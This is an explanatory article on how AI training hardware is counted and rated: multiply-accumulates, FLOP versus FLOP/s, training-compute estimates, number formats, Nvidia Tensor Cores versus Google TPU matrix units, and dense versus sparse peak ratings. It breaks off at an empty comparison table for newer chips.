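# Counting AI Training Hardware: Arithmetic Units, GPUs, TPUs and Useful Throughput

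## What training chips compute and how the work is measured

Companies train AI models on accelerators, which are processors built or adapted for AI arithmetic. Descriptions of this hardware use counts such as cores, chips, GPUs, operations per second and total operations. Each count measures something different, and converting one into another requires knowing more about the chip, the number format and the program it runs. Some export controls and AI laws also use these counts, so misreading one can matter outside engineering.

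### Matrix multiplication

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The network's layers hold matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the predictions. To process a text, the computer turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by the matrices of one layer after another.

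These multiplications take up most of the computing time. *MatrixFlow* (2025) cites earlier work that put their share above 99% for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, running on a processor without an accelerator. *Empowering Vector Architectures for ML* (2025) puts it above 80% for large language models. The share depends on the machine, because the remaining steps take up a larger part of the total time when a chip multiplies matrices quickly.

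Matrix multiplication also suits fast hardware unusually well. Doubling the side length of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so a chip does more arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, gives this as a large part of the reason AI developers favour networks that consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

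The chip multiplies matrices. For example, it might multiply a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by one with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of the result combines one row of the left matrix with one column of the right one.

| Entry of the result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 | 19 |
| Top right | 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 | 22 |
| Bottom left | 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 | 43 |
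| Bottom right | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 | 50 |

For the top-left entry, starting from a running sum of zero, the chip adds 1 × 5 to reach 5 and then adds 2 × 7 to reach 19. Each of these two steps is a multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to the running sum. The four entries take two steps each, for a total of eight multiply-accumulates. In general, multiplying a matrix of M rows and K columns by a matrix of K rows and N columns takes M × N × K multiply-accumulates, according to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*.

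By convention, a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the example takes 16. Working it out by hand takes only 12, eight multiplications and four additions, because the first product in each sum doesn't need to be added to zero. This difference is negligible for the long rows and columns of a real model. Some authors create a bigger discrepancy by counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation, which halves their totals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the research organisation fills its database of AI models, converts such figures to two operations per multiply-accumulate, to match how chip makers usually report performance.

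### Amounts of work and speeds

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed, and multiplying it by time gives the amount of work in FLOP. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) calculates this for the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU rated at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in a common 16-bit format. In one hour, or 3,600 seconds, it could perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

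Many writers use almost the same abbreviation for a number of operations and for a speed. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that many papers, especially in computer vision, write "FLOPS" for a number of operations, although the hardware industry uses it for a speed. NVIDIA's guide to matrix multiplication also uses it for a number of operations. Sander (2026), of the chip designer AMD, uses "FLOPs" for three different GPU speeds in *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*. Readers often have to work out from the context which quantity the author means.

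Confusing the speed of computation with the amount can lead to very large errors. A reply to the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* quoted someone who was puzzled that the human brain uses about 10¹⁶ "flops" while training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ "flops", ten million times more. The first figure is a speed, in operations per second, while the second is a total number of operations. If both numbers are right, a brain would perform as many operations as the training run in ten million seconds, or roughly 100 days.

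Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. The total includes integer operations in case AI training moves away from floating-point numbers.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token in the forward and backward passes of training combined. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions, and each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate per token, which is 2 operations. The backward pass calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the prediction error. This takes two matrix multiplications per layer, each as large as the one in the forward pass, so it adds 4 operations.

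The algebra is short. Let *A* hold the inputs to a layer, with one row for each of *N* tokens and *P* numbers in each row. Let *B* be the layer's parameters, a matrix of *P* rows and *M* columns. The forward pass computes *C* = *AB*, at a cost of 2*NPM* operations. Write d*C* for the sensitivity of the error to each entry of *C*, and use d*B* and d*A* in the same way. Then:

- d*B* = *A*ᵀ d*C*, which shows how to adjust the parameters, costs 2*NPM*.
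- d*A* = d*C* *B*ᵀ, which the computer passes back to the preceding layer, costs 2*NPM*.

(The raised T swaps rows and columns.) The sum is 6*NPM*. Since the matrix has *PM* parameters, this is 6 operations per parameter per token. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, credits the formula to papers by OpenAI and DeepMind that proposed it and tested it experimentally.

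Many recent models need one adjustment. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its layers into many separate blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters of the unused experts do no arithmetic for that token, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes such a model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens before the later stages of fine-tuning. The estimate is

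6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 33 times too high. A single H100 running at its full rated speed would need about 2.7 million hours, or more than 300 years, to perform 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula leaves out the part of the attention step's arithmetic that involves no parameters. In this step, a model compares the tokens of a text with one another, and the omitted work grows with the square of the text's length. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model derives a ratio of *T*/8*D* between this extra work and the work that the formula covers, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens and *D* is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. With *D* at 8,192, the extra work adds about 6% for a text of 4,096 tokens and equals the work that the formula covers at around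 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro handles texts of up to a million tokens, but the standard ratio does not apply to it because its designers compressed the attention step to reduce the computation.

Recomputation is another source of error. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*. The chip performs these extra operations, but they don't change the resulting model.

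### Number formats

The precision of the numbers affects a chip's speed but not the count of operations. A number format sets how many bits the computer uses for each number and how it divides them. In a floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent that sets the size of the number, and the rest hold its significant digits. FP32 uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16 and covers about the same range as FP32, but with fewer significant digits. FP8 uses 8 bits and FP4 uses 4.

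The usual four-bit format, FP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so 2.4 rounds to 2 and 5.2 rounds to 6. Nvidia's version makes this usable by scaling each block of 16 numbers to fit the available range and storing the scale factor with the block.

Chips run faster with less precise numbers, because shorter numbers need less memory and simpler calculations. Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) rates the company's Blackwell GPUs at twice the speed in FP8 as in BF16. It rates FP4 at four times the BF16 speed on the GB200 system and six times on the later GB300. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that, across the industry, peak speed usually rises in proportion as the number of bits falls, and that the major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

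Training in FP4 is newer. Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in FP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the FP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 version 62.62%, but the FP4 model did somewhat worse on coding. The researchers had to keep part of the network in more precise formats, including the attention step and about 16% of the main matrix layers. When they put all of those layers into FP4, training failed to converge. The rated FP4 speed therefore applied to most of the arithmetic in this run but not all of it. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (October 2026) compares methods on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

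A format can also save memory without adding speed. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts' parameters in FP4 but multiplies them by FP8 data, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that existing hardware runs this mixture no faster than FP8 alone. Chips commonly mix formats internally too. Google's TPUs multiply BF16 numbers and keep the running sum in FP32, as Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains, so that small rounding errors do not pile up over thousands of additions.

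Total operation counts are awkward to compare because an FP4 operation and an FP32 operation each count as one. Epoch AI's database does not correct for precision. Hardware comparisons have the same problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) rates machines by their speed at 16-bit precision, which 92% of the machines in its data support, and acknowledges that this understates what companies gained by moving to fewer bits.

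### The chips and the levels of counting

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a programmable processor with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. The same chip can train a language model, draw images or run a scientific simulation. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip Google designed specifically for neural networks. It does most of its arithmetic in large grids of multiply-accumulators that pass results directly to one another.

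Nvidia is the largest seller of accelerators. Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which places the manufacturing orders with TSMC in Taiwan. The other main designers in 2026 are Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct), and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs.

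A count of such hardware can refer to any of several levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | A circuit for one small calculation, such as a multiply-accumulate | One of 65,536 cells in a 256 × 256 TPU grid |
| Core | A processing unit within a chip; its size varies by company | Nvidia's Tensor Core, Google's TensorCore |
| Die | One piece of silicon | Half of the silicon processor in a Blackwell GPU |
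| Package | The sealed part on sale, with one or more dies | One Blackwell GPU |
| Server | A computer that contains several packages | A machine with eight H100s |
| Rack | A cabinet of connected equipment | Nvidia's NVL72, with 72 Blackwell GPUs |
| Cluster | Many servers or racks on one network | The machines that share a training run |

"Core" is the most ambiguous term in the table. An Nvidia GPU has hundreds of Tensor Cores, which are small matrix units, while a TPU has one or two TensorCores, which are large processors. "GPU" is ambiguous too, because it can refer to a die or a package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments of Blackwell GPUs outside China at six million through October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* points out that he was counting dies. Each package contains two dies, so the total was three million GPUs in the ordinary sense. Similarly, an NVL72 rack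 holds 72 GPUs if packages are counted, or 144 if dies are counted.

### From arithmetic units to training compute

A chip's peak throughput is the number of its arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each performs per clock cycle and the number of cycles per second. Useful throughput is the rate at which the chip performs operations that the training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30 to 50% of the peak in large runs. Training compute is useful throughput multiplied by the duration of the run, summed over all the chips.

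Epoch AI's estimate for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020, follows the last part of this chain. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia GPU. The chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumed that 30% of the peak was useful, which gives

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

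The 30% figure is the weak point because developers often do not publish the real one. When a model's parameters and training data are known, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly.

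## Arithmetic units inside GPUs and TPUs

The V100's rated speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which Epoch AI used in its ImageGPT estimate, follows from the number of multiply-accumulators on the chip and its clock speed. Finding the right number of multiply-accumulators is the hard part, because GPUs and TPUs arrange them differently and companies often advertise counts of other things.

### How a GPU multiplies matrices

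Nvidia builds a GPU from many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor. Each multiprocessor has its own instruction unit, a small amount of fast memory, and both CUDA cores and Tensor Cores. A CUDA core is a general-purpose arithmetic unit that works on one pair of numbers at a time. A Tensor Core multiplies small blocks of two matrices. Each multiprocessor in the H100 has 128 CUDA cores and four Tensor Cores (NVIDIA, 2022). The main server version, the SXM5, has 132 multiprocessors, for a total of 16,896 CUDA cores and 528 Tensor Cores.

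Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores with the V100 in 2017. *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025) attributes the decision to the energy used to issue instructions. Issuing one instruction on a GPU takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a simple 16-bit operation takes only 1.5. A GPU that issues a separate instruction for each operation therefore uses about twenty times as much energy on instructions as on arithmetic. A matrix instruction covers hundreds or thousands of multiply-accumulates, so the instruction energy for each one is much smaller.

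A large multiplication on a GPU goes roughly like this:

1. The software divides the result matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a multiprocessor.
2. The multiprocessor copies part of the rows and columns it needs from the GPU's main memory into its own fast memory.
3. Threads, which are parallel strands of the program, load small blocks of both matrices into registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units.
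4. The threads issue a matrix instruction. The Tensor Cores multiply the blocks and add the products to the tile's running sums.
5. The multiprocessor repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the end of the rows and columns, then writes the finished tile to main memory.

Nvidia has enlarged the fourth step with each generation. One V100 instruction multiplies a block of 8 × 4 numbers by a block of 4 × 8, which takes 256 multiply-accumulates. A typical A100 instruction performs 2,048, and the largest 16-bit instruction on the H100 performs 262,144. Nvidia has also shortened the third step. The H100's Tensor Cores can read their inputs directly from the multiprocessor's fast memory, and Blackwell GPUs have a separate memory for the Tensor Cores, so the matrices no longer pass through the threads' registers.

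CUDA cores still do the work that isn't matrix multiplication, such as the nonlinear functions between layers. They can also help with matrix multiplication itself. Patel and Chen report that the H100's Tensor Cores keep FP8 running sums in a 22-bit format instead of full FP32. To protect accuracy in training, the software has to move the partial sums to the CUDA cores at regular intervals and add them there.

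### How a TPU multiplies matrices

A TPU has far fewer units than a GPU, but they are much larger. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p* describes a chip with two TensorCores, each containing four matrix units, a vector unit and a scalar unit. Each matrix unit in this chip is a grid of 128 × 128 multiply-accumulators, or 16,384 in all. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array because data move through it in regular pulses, like blood pumped by a heart. Jouppi (2025) writes in *Architectures for the AI Era* that the idea dates from the 1970s, but mainstream computer designers had largely forgotten it when Google began its first TPU in 2013.

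A two-by-two grid of cells can do the multiplication from the previous section, where the left matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the right matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The chip first loads the right matrix into the grid, so the top cells hold 5 and 6 and the bottom cells hold 7 and 8. It then feeds in the left matrix from the side, sending 1 and then 3 into the top row and, starting one clock cycle later, 2 and then 4 into the bottom row. Each cell multiplies the incoming number by the one it holds and adds any sum arriving from above, then passes the new sum down and the incoming number to the right.

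| Cycle | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The four entries of the result, 19, 43, 22 and 50, come out of the bottom cells. No cell has to read or write memory between its multiplication and the next cell's addition. In this tiny example, the cells are idle half the time. With a long stream of data, each row directly follows the previous one, which keeps the whole grid busy.

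*How to Think About TPUs*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a full-size 128 × 128 grid that can multiply an 8 × 128 block of data by a 128 × 128 block of parameters every eight cycles. That is 8 × 128 × 128 ÷ 8 = 16,384 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or one per cell. Meanwhile, the chip copies the next blocks from main memory into a smaller memory next to the grid and sends finished results back, so the grid is not left idle. The TPU's vector unit does the work that CUDA cores do in a GPU.

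### From units to peak speed

The peak speed of either design comes from the same formula:

**peak = multiply-accumulators × 2 × clock rate**

The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The clock rate is the number of cycles per second, usually in gigahertz (GHz), or billions. In BF16, each H100 Tensor Core performs 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle, so the four in a multiprocessor perform 2,048. The two chips then come out as follows:

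- H100: 132 × 2,048 × 2 × (1.83 × 10⁹) ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s.
- TPU v5p: 2 × 4 × 16,384 × 2 × (1.75 × 10⁹) ≈ 459 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

Both results match the companies' ratings. The H100 has two maximum clock rates, which *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) gives as 1.83 GHz for the Tensor Cores in BF16 and other low-precision formats and 1.98 GHz for the rest of the multiprocessor. Using the higher rate for the Tensor Cores would put the peak at 1,071 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 8% too high.

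Google's specification for the v5p lists no clock rate. XPU.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?* gives 1.75 GHz. This fits the official peak almost exactly, but that is weak confirmation because the figure could have been calculated from the peak and the number of units.

The same article shows how such a division can go wrong. Google had announced that Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, would have about ten times the v5p's peak. XPU.pub inferred that Ironwood's grids were four times as large as the v5p's and that each would do four times as much work per cycle in FP8 as in BF16. Because that made sixteen times the work per cycle for only ten times the speed, XPU.pub estimated a slower clock, of 1.1 GHz. However, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists Ironwood at 4,614 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP8 and 2,307 × 10¹² in BF16, so FP8 is only twice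 as fast. If the rest of the inference is right, the clock must run at about 2.2 GHz, twice XPU.pub's estimate.

The companies' published counts give the H100 16,896 "cores" and the v5p two, but the H100's peak throughput is only 2.2 times as high. Nearly all of this difference comes from the number of multiply-accumulators. The H100's Tensor Cores contain 270,336 and the v5p's matrix units contain 131,072, a ratio of 2.06. The H100's slightly faster clock accounts for the rest.

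The figure of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s covers only the Tensor Cores. The chip's 16,896 CUDA cores are more numerous and better known, but slower for training. If each performs one FP32 multiply-accumulate per cycle at 1.98 GHz, together they reach about 67 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fifteenth of the Tensor Cores' speed in BF16.

### Tensor Cores in the V100, A100 and H100

Counting Tensor Cores instead doesn't solve the problem, even when comparing only Nvidia GPUs. *Accelerating Drug Discovery in AutoDock-GPU with Tensor Cores* (2024) lists 640 Tensor Cores for the V100 and 432 for its successor, the A100, whose peak throughput is two and a half times as high. *Virgo* (2024), a proposal for a new GPU design, gives the number of multiply-accumulators in each Tensor Core, which the core count leaves out.

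| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Cores | 640 | 432 | 528 |
| Multiply-accumulators in each | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| Multiply-accumulators in total | 40,960 | 110,592 | 270,336 |
| Clock rate implied by the peak (GHz) | 1.53 | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Peak in 16-bit formats (10¹² FLOP/s) | 125 | 312 | 989 |

From the V100 to the H100, the number of Tensor Cores fell by 17.5% while peak throughput rose about eightfold, so ranking the chips by Tensor Core count would put the oldest first. Most of the gain came from larger Tensor Cores, and the faster clock added about 20%.

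*Virgo* estimates the size of the units from the chips' speeds and clock rates. Relying on these estimates alone would make this explanation circular, but other descriptions of the hardware agree with them. Patel and Chen say a V100 Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 blocks per cycle, which takes 64 multiply-accumulates. They say an A100 Tensor Core performs 512 operations per cycle, or 256 multiply-accumulates. NVIDIA states that an H100 multiprocessor does twice as much matrix work per cycle as an A100 multiprocessor. Both multiprocessors have four Tensor Cores, so each H100 Tensor Core has 512 multiply-accumulators.

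NVIDIA also breaks down the improvement from the A100 to the H100. The number of multiprocessors grew by 22%, each does twice as much per cycle, and the clock is about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying the three factors together gives 3.2, the ratio between the two chips' peak throughput in 16-bit formats.

For the Blackwell GPUs in the GB200 system, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* multiplies 148 multiprocessors by 8,192 operations per multiprocessor per cycle and 2.062 GHz to get a peak of 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is two and a half times the H100's peak, with only 12% more multiprocessors. The clock rate is an assumption, because Nvidia has not published a separate figure for Blackwell's Tensor Cores.

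### Tensor Cores and TensorCores

Nvidia's Tensor Core and Google's TensorCore are different things, despite their nearly identical names. Both names come from "tensor", a term for an array of numbers, such as a list, a matrix or a stack of matrices. The word is popular in the industry's product names. The Chip Letter's *Google's First Tensor Processing Unit* also lists TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and Google Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones.

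A TensorCore in the v5p contains 65,536 multiply-accumulators in its four grids, 128 times as many as an H100 Tensor Core. It also includes a vector unit for other arithmetic and a scalar unit that controls the work. Its closest counterpart in a GPU is a whole streaming multiprocessor, which also combines matrix units, general-purpose arithmetic and control. The matrix unit is the part of a TPU most like a Tensor Core.

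The two-core design makes TPUs easy to miscount. Google Cloud names v5p machines by their number of TensorCores, so a customer who rents a "v5p-128" gets 64 chips. Device counts in software can also differ from chip counts. *How To Scale Your Model* explains that the two TensorCores on a v4 or v5p chip share their memory and work as one large accelerator. On Ironwood, each TensorCore has its own memory space, and Google's programming library JAX lists it as a separate device. The basic setup in *Fuse-All MoE Inference Kernel with Load Balancing on TPUs* (2026) therefore has sixteen devices but only eight chips.

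AMD and Cerebras, a company that makes wafer-sized chips, have their own terms.

| Term | Meaning | Closest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA core (Nvidia) | One general-purpose arithmetic lane | AMD's stream processor |
| Tensor Core (Nvidia) | A small matrix unit | A TPU's matrix unit, which is far larger |
| TensorCore (Google) | A large processor with matrix, vector and scalar units | Nvidia's streaming multiprocessor |
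| Stream processor (AMD) | One general-purpose arithmetic lane | Nvidia's CUDA core |
| Core (Cerebras) | A small processor with its own memory, repeated across a wafer-sized chip | None |

AMD's count of stream processors excludes the separate matrix units in its accelerators, so it is as poor a guide to training speed as the number of CUDA cores. A Cerebras core is a complete small processor, so calculating peak throughput from the number of cores also requires knowing how many multiply-accumulates each core performs per cycle.

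### Outdated counts in Google's documentation

Google Cloud's introduction to TPU architecture understates the number of arithmetic units in modern GPUs, even though Google designs chips itself. In June 2026, it still gave the usual range as 2,500 to 5,000. The H100, by then four years old, has more than three times the upper figure in CUDA cores alone. Including the multiply-accumulators in its Tensor Cores raises the count to more than 50 times that figure.

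This distorts the page's comparison. Google Cloud's example of a TPU is the v3, which has two grids of 128 × 128 units on one processor, or 32,768 in total. The H100 has about twice as many multiply-accumulators for matrices as the v5p, a much newer TPU than the v3, but a reader of the page would conclude that TPUs have many times more arithmetic units than GPUs. Google Cloud also writes that a GPU has to access registers or shared memory for every calculation. That is a fair description of CUDA cores, but a Tensor Core performs many multiplications with each block of numbers it reads.

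The other error is that Google Cloud gives every TPU matrix unit the same speed, 16K multiply-accumulates per cycle. It describes these units as grids of 128 × 128 multiply-accumulators in older TPUs and 256 × 256 in two newer models, the v6e and Ironwood. The speed is right for the smaller grid, which has 16,384 cells, but the larger one has 65,536. How To Scale Your Model states that the v6e's grid can perform four times as many operations per cycle as the smaller one.

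The published peaks also support the larger figure. How To Scale Your Model lists 197 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the v5e, which has the smaller grids, and 920 × 10¹² for the v6e, 4.7 times as much. Grids four times as large and a modestly faster clock would explain the increase. If each grid still performed only 16K multiply-accumulates per cycle, the v6e would need several times as many grids or an implausibly fast clock. Google probably updated the grid sizes when the new chips came out but forgot to update the number of operations per cycle. Using 16K in the peak formula for a new TPU would give a quarter of the correct result.

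### Large and small units

Google and Nvidia chose different unit sizes for reasons beyond speed. The main advantage of a large grid is that it reuses data more. When a V100 Tensor Core multiplies two 4 × 4 blocks, it uses each number it reads in four multiplications. In a 256 × 256 grid, each incoming number passes through 256 cells and is multiplied once in each. Doubling the side of a grid quadruples the arithmetic per cycle but only doubles the incoming numbers needed to keep the grid busy.

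Reusing fetched numbers saves energy because reading a number often takes more energy than multiplying it. Jouppi, whose slides present the work of Google's TPU team, gives this as the original reason for the design. In an ordinary processor, control logic and access to memory and registers use most of the energy in a matrix multiplication. He says a 256 × 256 grid uses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold. These are a designer's figures for his own chip, and they compare it with general-purpose processors, not with GPUs that have Tensor Cores.

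Large grids are less flexible because they are efficient only when the matrices fill them. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* cites gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose attention step uses blocks only 64 numbers wide, so a TPU pads the rest of its 256 × 256 grid with zeros. Control is also more centralised in a TPU. *How To Scale Your Model* describes a single scalar unit that directs four matrix units and a vector unit with 2,048 arithmetic units. This makes the hardware efficient but limits what programs can do when the next step depends on the data. Each of the H100's 132 multiprocessors, by contrast, has its own instruction unit.

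GPU and TPU designs have become more similar. Nvidia's Tensor Cores grew eightfold in size from the V100 to the H100, and in Blackwell GPUs two neighbouring multiprocessors can share the inputs of one multiplication. *Virgo* goes further, proposing a matrix unit shared by a whole cluster of GPU cores, partly to save energy.

Small units also make manufacturing defects easier to cope with. The full H100 die has 144 multiprocessors, but Nvidia sells the SXM5 version with 132 in use. Nvidia's announcement gives no reason, but the usual explanation is that chip makers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die instead of throwing it away. Losing one of 144 multiprocessors lowers the die's peak by 0.7%, whereas losing one of the v5p's eight matrix units would lower its peak by 12.5% unless the designers had built in spare cells.

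Counts also differ because some sources include units that are switched off in the product. The full H100 die has 18,432 CUDA cores and 576 Tensor Cores, 9% more of each than the chip on sale. The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* lists 512 physical and 432 active Tensor Cores for the A100's generation. For the V100's generation it gives 672 for both, although other sources put the V100 at 640. The formula supports 640, which gives the V100's rated 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the clock rate in the table above, while 672 would give 131 × 10¹².

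### When a unit count is informative

A unit count gives the relative peak speed of two chips only if they have the same design, use the same number format and run at the same clock rate. Two versions of Nvidia's H100, built on the same die, nearly meet these conditions. The PCIe version, which fits a standard expansion slot, has 114 multiprocessors, and the SXM5 version has 132. When Nvidia announced them, it estimated their 16-bit peaks at 800 × 10¹² and 1,000 × 10¹² FLOP/s, respectively. Scaling the SXM5 estimate by the number of multiprocessors gives 864 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the PCIe version, which is 8% above Nvidia's estimate and implies that the PCIe version has a slower clock.

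Over longer periods, faster clocks can raise peak throughput more than additional units do. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multiply-accumulators running at 0.7 GHz, for a peak of 92 × 10¹² operations per second on 8-bit integers. The TPU v5p has twice as many multiply-accumulators and a clock two and a half times as fast, so its peak in BF16 is five times as high.

A chip's throughput can depend on the number format. The H100's Tensor Cores work twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, while Google Cloud rates the v5p at 459 × 10¹² FLOP/s in both. With the same number of units, the H100 is therefore 2.2 times as fast as the v5p in BF16 and 4.3 times as fast in FP8.

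## Peak speed ratings and what they assume

The H100's peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s applies to BF16 arithmetic at the Tensor Cores' maximum clock rate. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s for the same chip and format because that figure includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The page's FP8 figure, 3,958 × 10¹² FLOP/s, also includes them, and it is higher because FP8 numbers are shorter, so the chip can multiply more of them per cycle.

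### The H100's ratings by format

The H100 has a separate rating for each number format, and some formats run on different units. The table gives Nvidia's ratings for the SXM version in 10¹² operations per second. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication, and "sparse" means it skips half of them. For the four fastest rows, Nvidia lists only the sparse figures, marked with an asterisk. *H100*, a University of Tübingen computing cluster guide, states that the dense figures are half as large.

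| Format and unit | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose units | 34 | none |
| FP64, Tensor Cores | 67 | none |
| FP32, CUDA cores | 67 | none |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 495 | 989 |
| BF16 and FP16, Tensor Cores | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8, Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |
| INT8 (8-bit integers), Tensor Cores | 1,979 | 3,958 |

FP64, or double precision, is the 64-bit format that most scientific simulations use. TF32 is an Nvidia format with the same range as FP32 but only about as many significant digits as FP16. The highest rating in the table is 116 times the lowest.

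The same rating can apply to two different number formats, depending on whether it assumes sparsity. A rating of 1,979 could be BF16 with sparsity or FP8 without it, and 989 could be TF32 with sparsity or BF16 without it. Nvidia also advertises "one petaflop of throughput for single-precision matrix-multiply operations" (here, 10¹⁵ operations per second). Single precision normally means FP32, in which the H100 reaches 67 × 10¹². The advertised figure requires rounding the inputs to TF32 and skipping half the multiplications.

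### Structured sparsity

The sparse ratings depend on 2:4 structured sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights (the parameters in a network's matrices) are zero. Suppose four weights are 3, 0, −1 and 0, and the matching inputs are 2, 5, 4 and 7. The sum of the products is 6 + 0 − 4 + 0 = 2. The chip stores only 3 and −1, with a short index of their positions. The Tensor Core uses the index to pick out the inputs 2 and 4, and gets the same answer with two multiply-accumulates instead of four.

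Nvidia counts all four in the sparse rating. The multipliers perform no more multiplications per cycle, but they finish a suitable matrix in half the time, so the rated speed doubles. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* notes that Nvidia has offered this since the Ampere generation, which includes the A100.

Ordinary training doesn't benefit, because very few of the weights are zero. Developers who want the pattern usually train the whole network first, then set the two smallest weights in each group of four to zero and train a little more to recover the lost accuracy. The gain comes in inference, when people use the finished model.

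Imposing the pattern from the start of training would give less than the rated speedup. Training requires three matrix multiplications for each layer. The forward pass, *AB*, adds up products along the columns of the weight matrix *B*. The backward pass calculates d*C* *B*ᵀ, which adds them up along the rows, and having two zeros in every four weights down a column does not guarantee two in every four across a row. The backward pass also calculates *A*ᵀ d*C*, which contains no weights. If only the forward pass ran at double speed, a third of the arithmetic would take half as long, and the total time would fall by a sixth.

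TPUs have no sparse rating. StorageReview traces this to the systolic array, in which every cell works on every cycle. Skipping single zeros would either stall the array or require extra hardware in front of it to unpack the data. Amazon added this hardware to its Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, so a systolic array doesn't rule out sparsity. The SparseCores in Google's TPUs look up scattered entries in large tables, mainly for recommendation systems, and are unrelated to 2:4 sparsity.

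### Newer chips

NVIDIA publishes its Blackwell ratings for servers with eight GPUs, so the B200 and B300 columns below divide them by eight. Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives only an FP4 rating for the TPU 8t, the company's new training chip, but states that FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix units, which implies an FP8 rating of about half the FP4 figure. All figures are in 10¹² operations per second.

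| Format | B200 | B300 | Rubin | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
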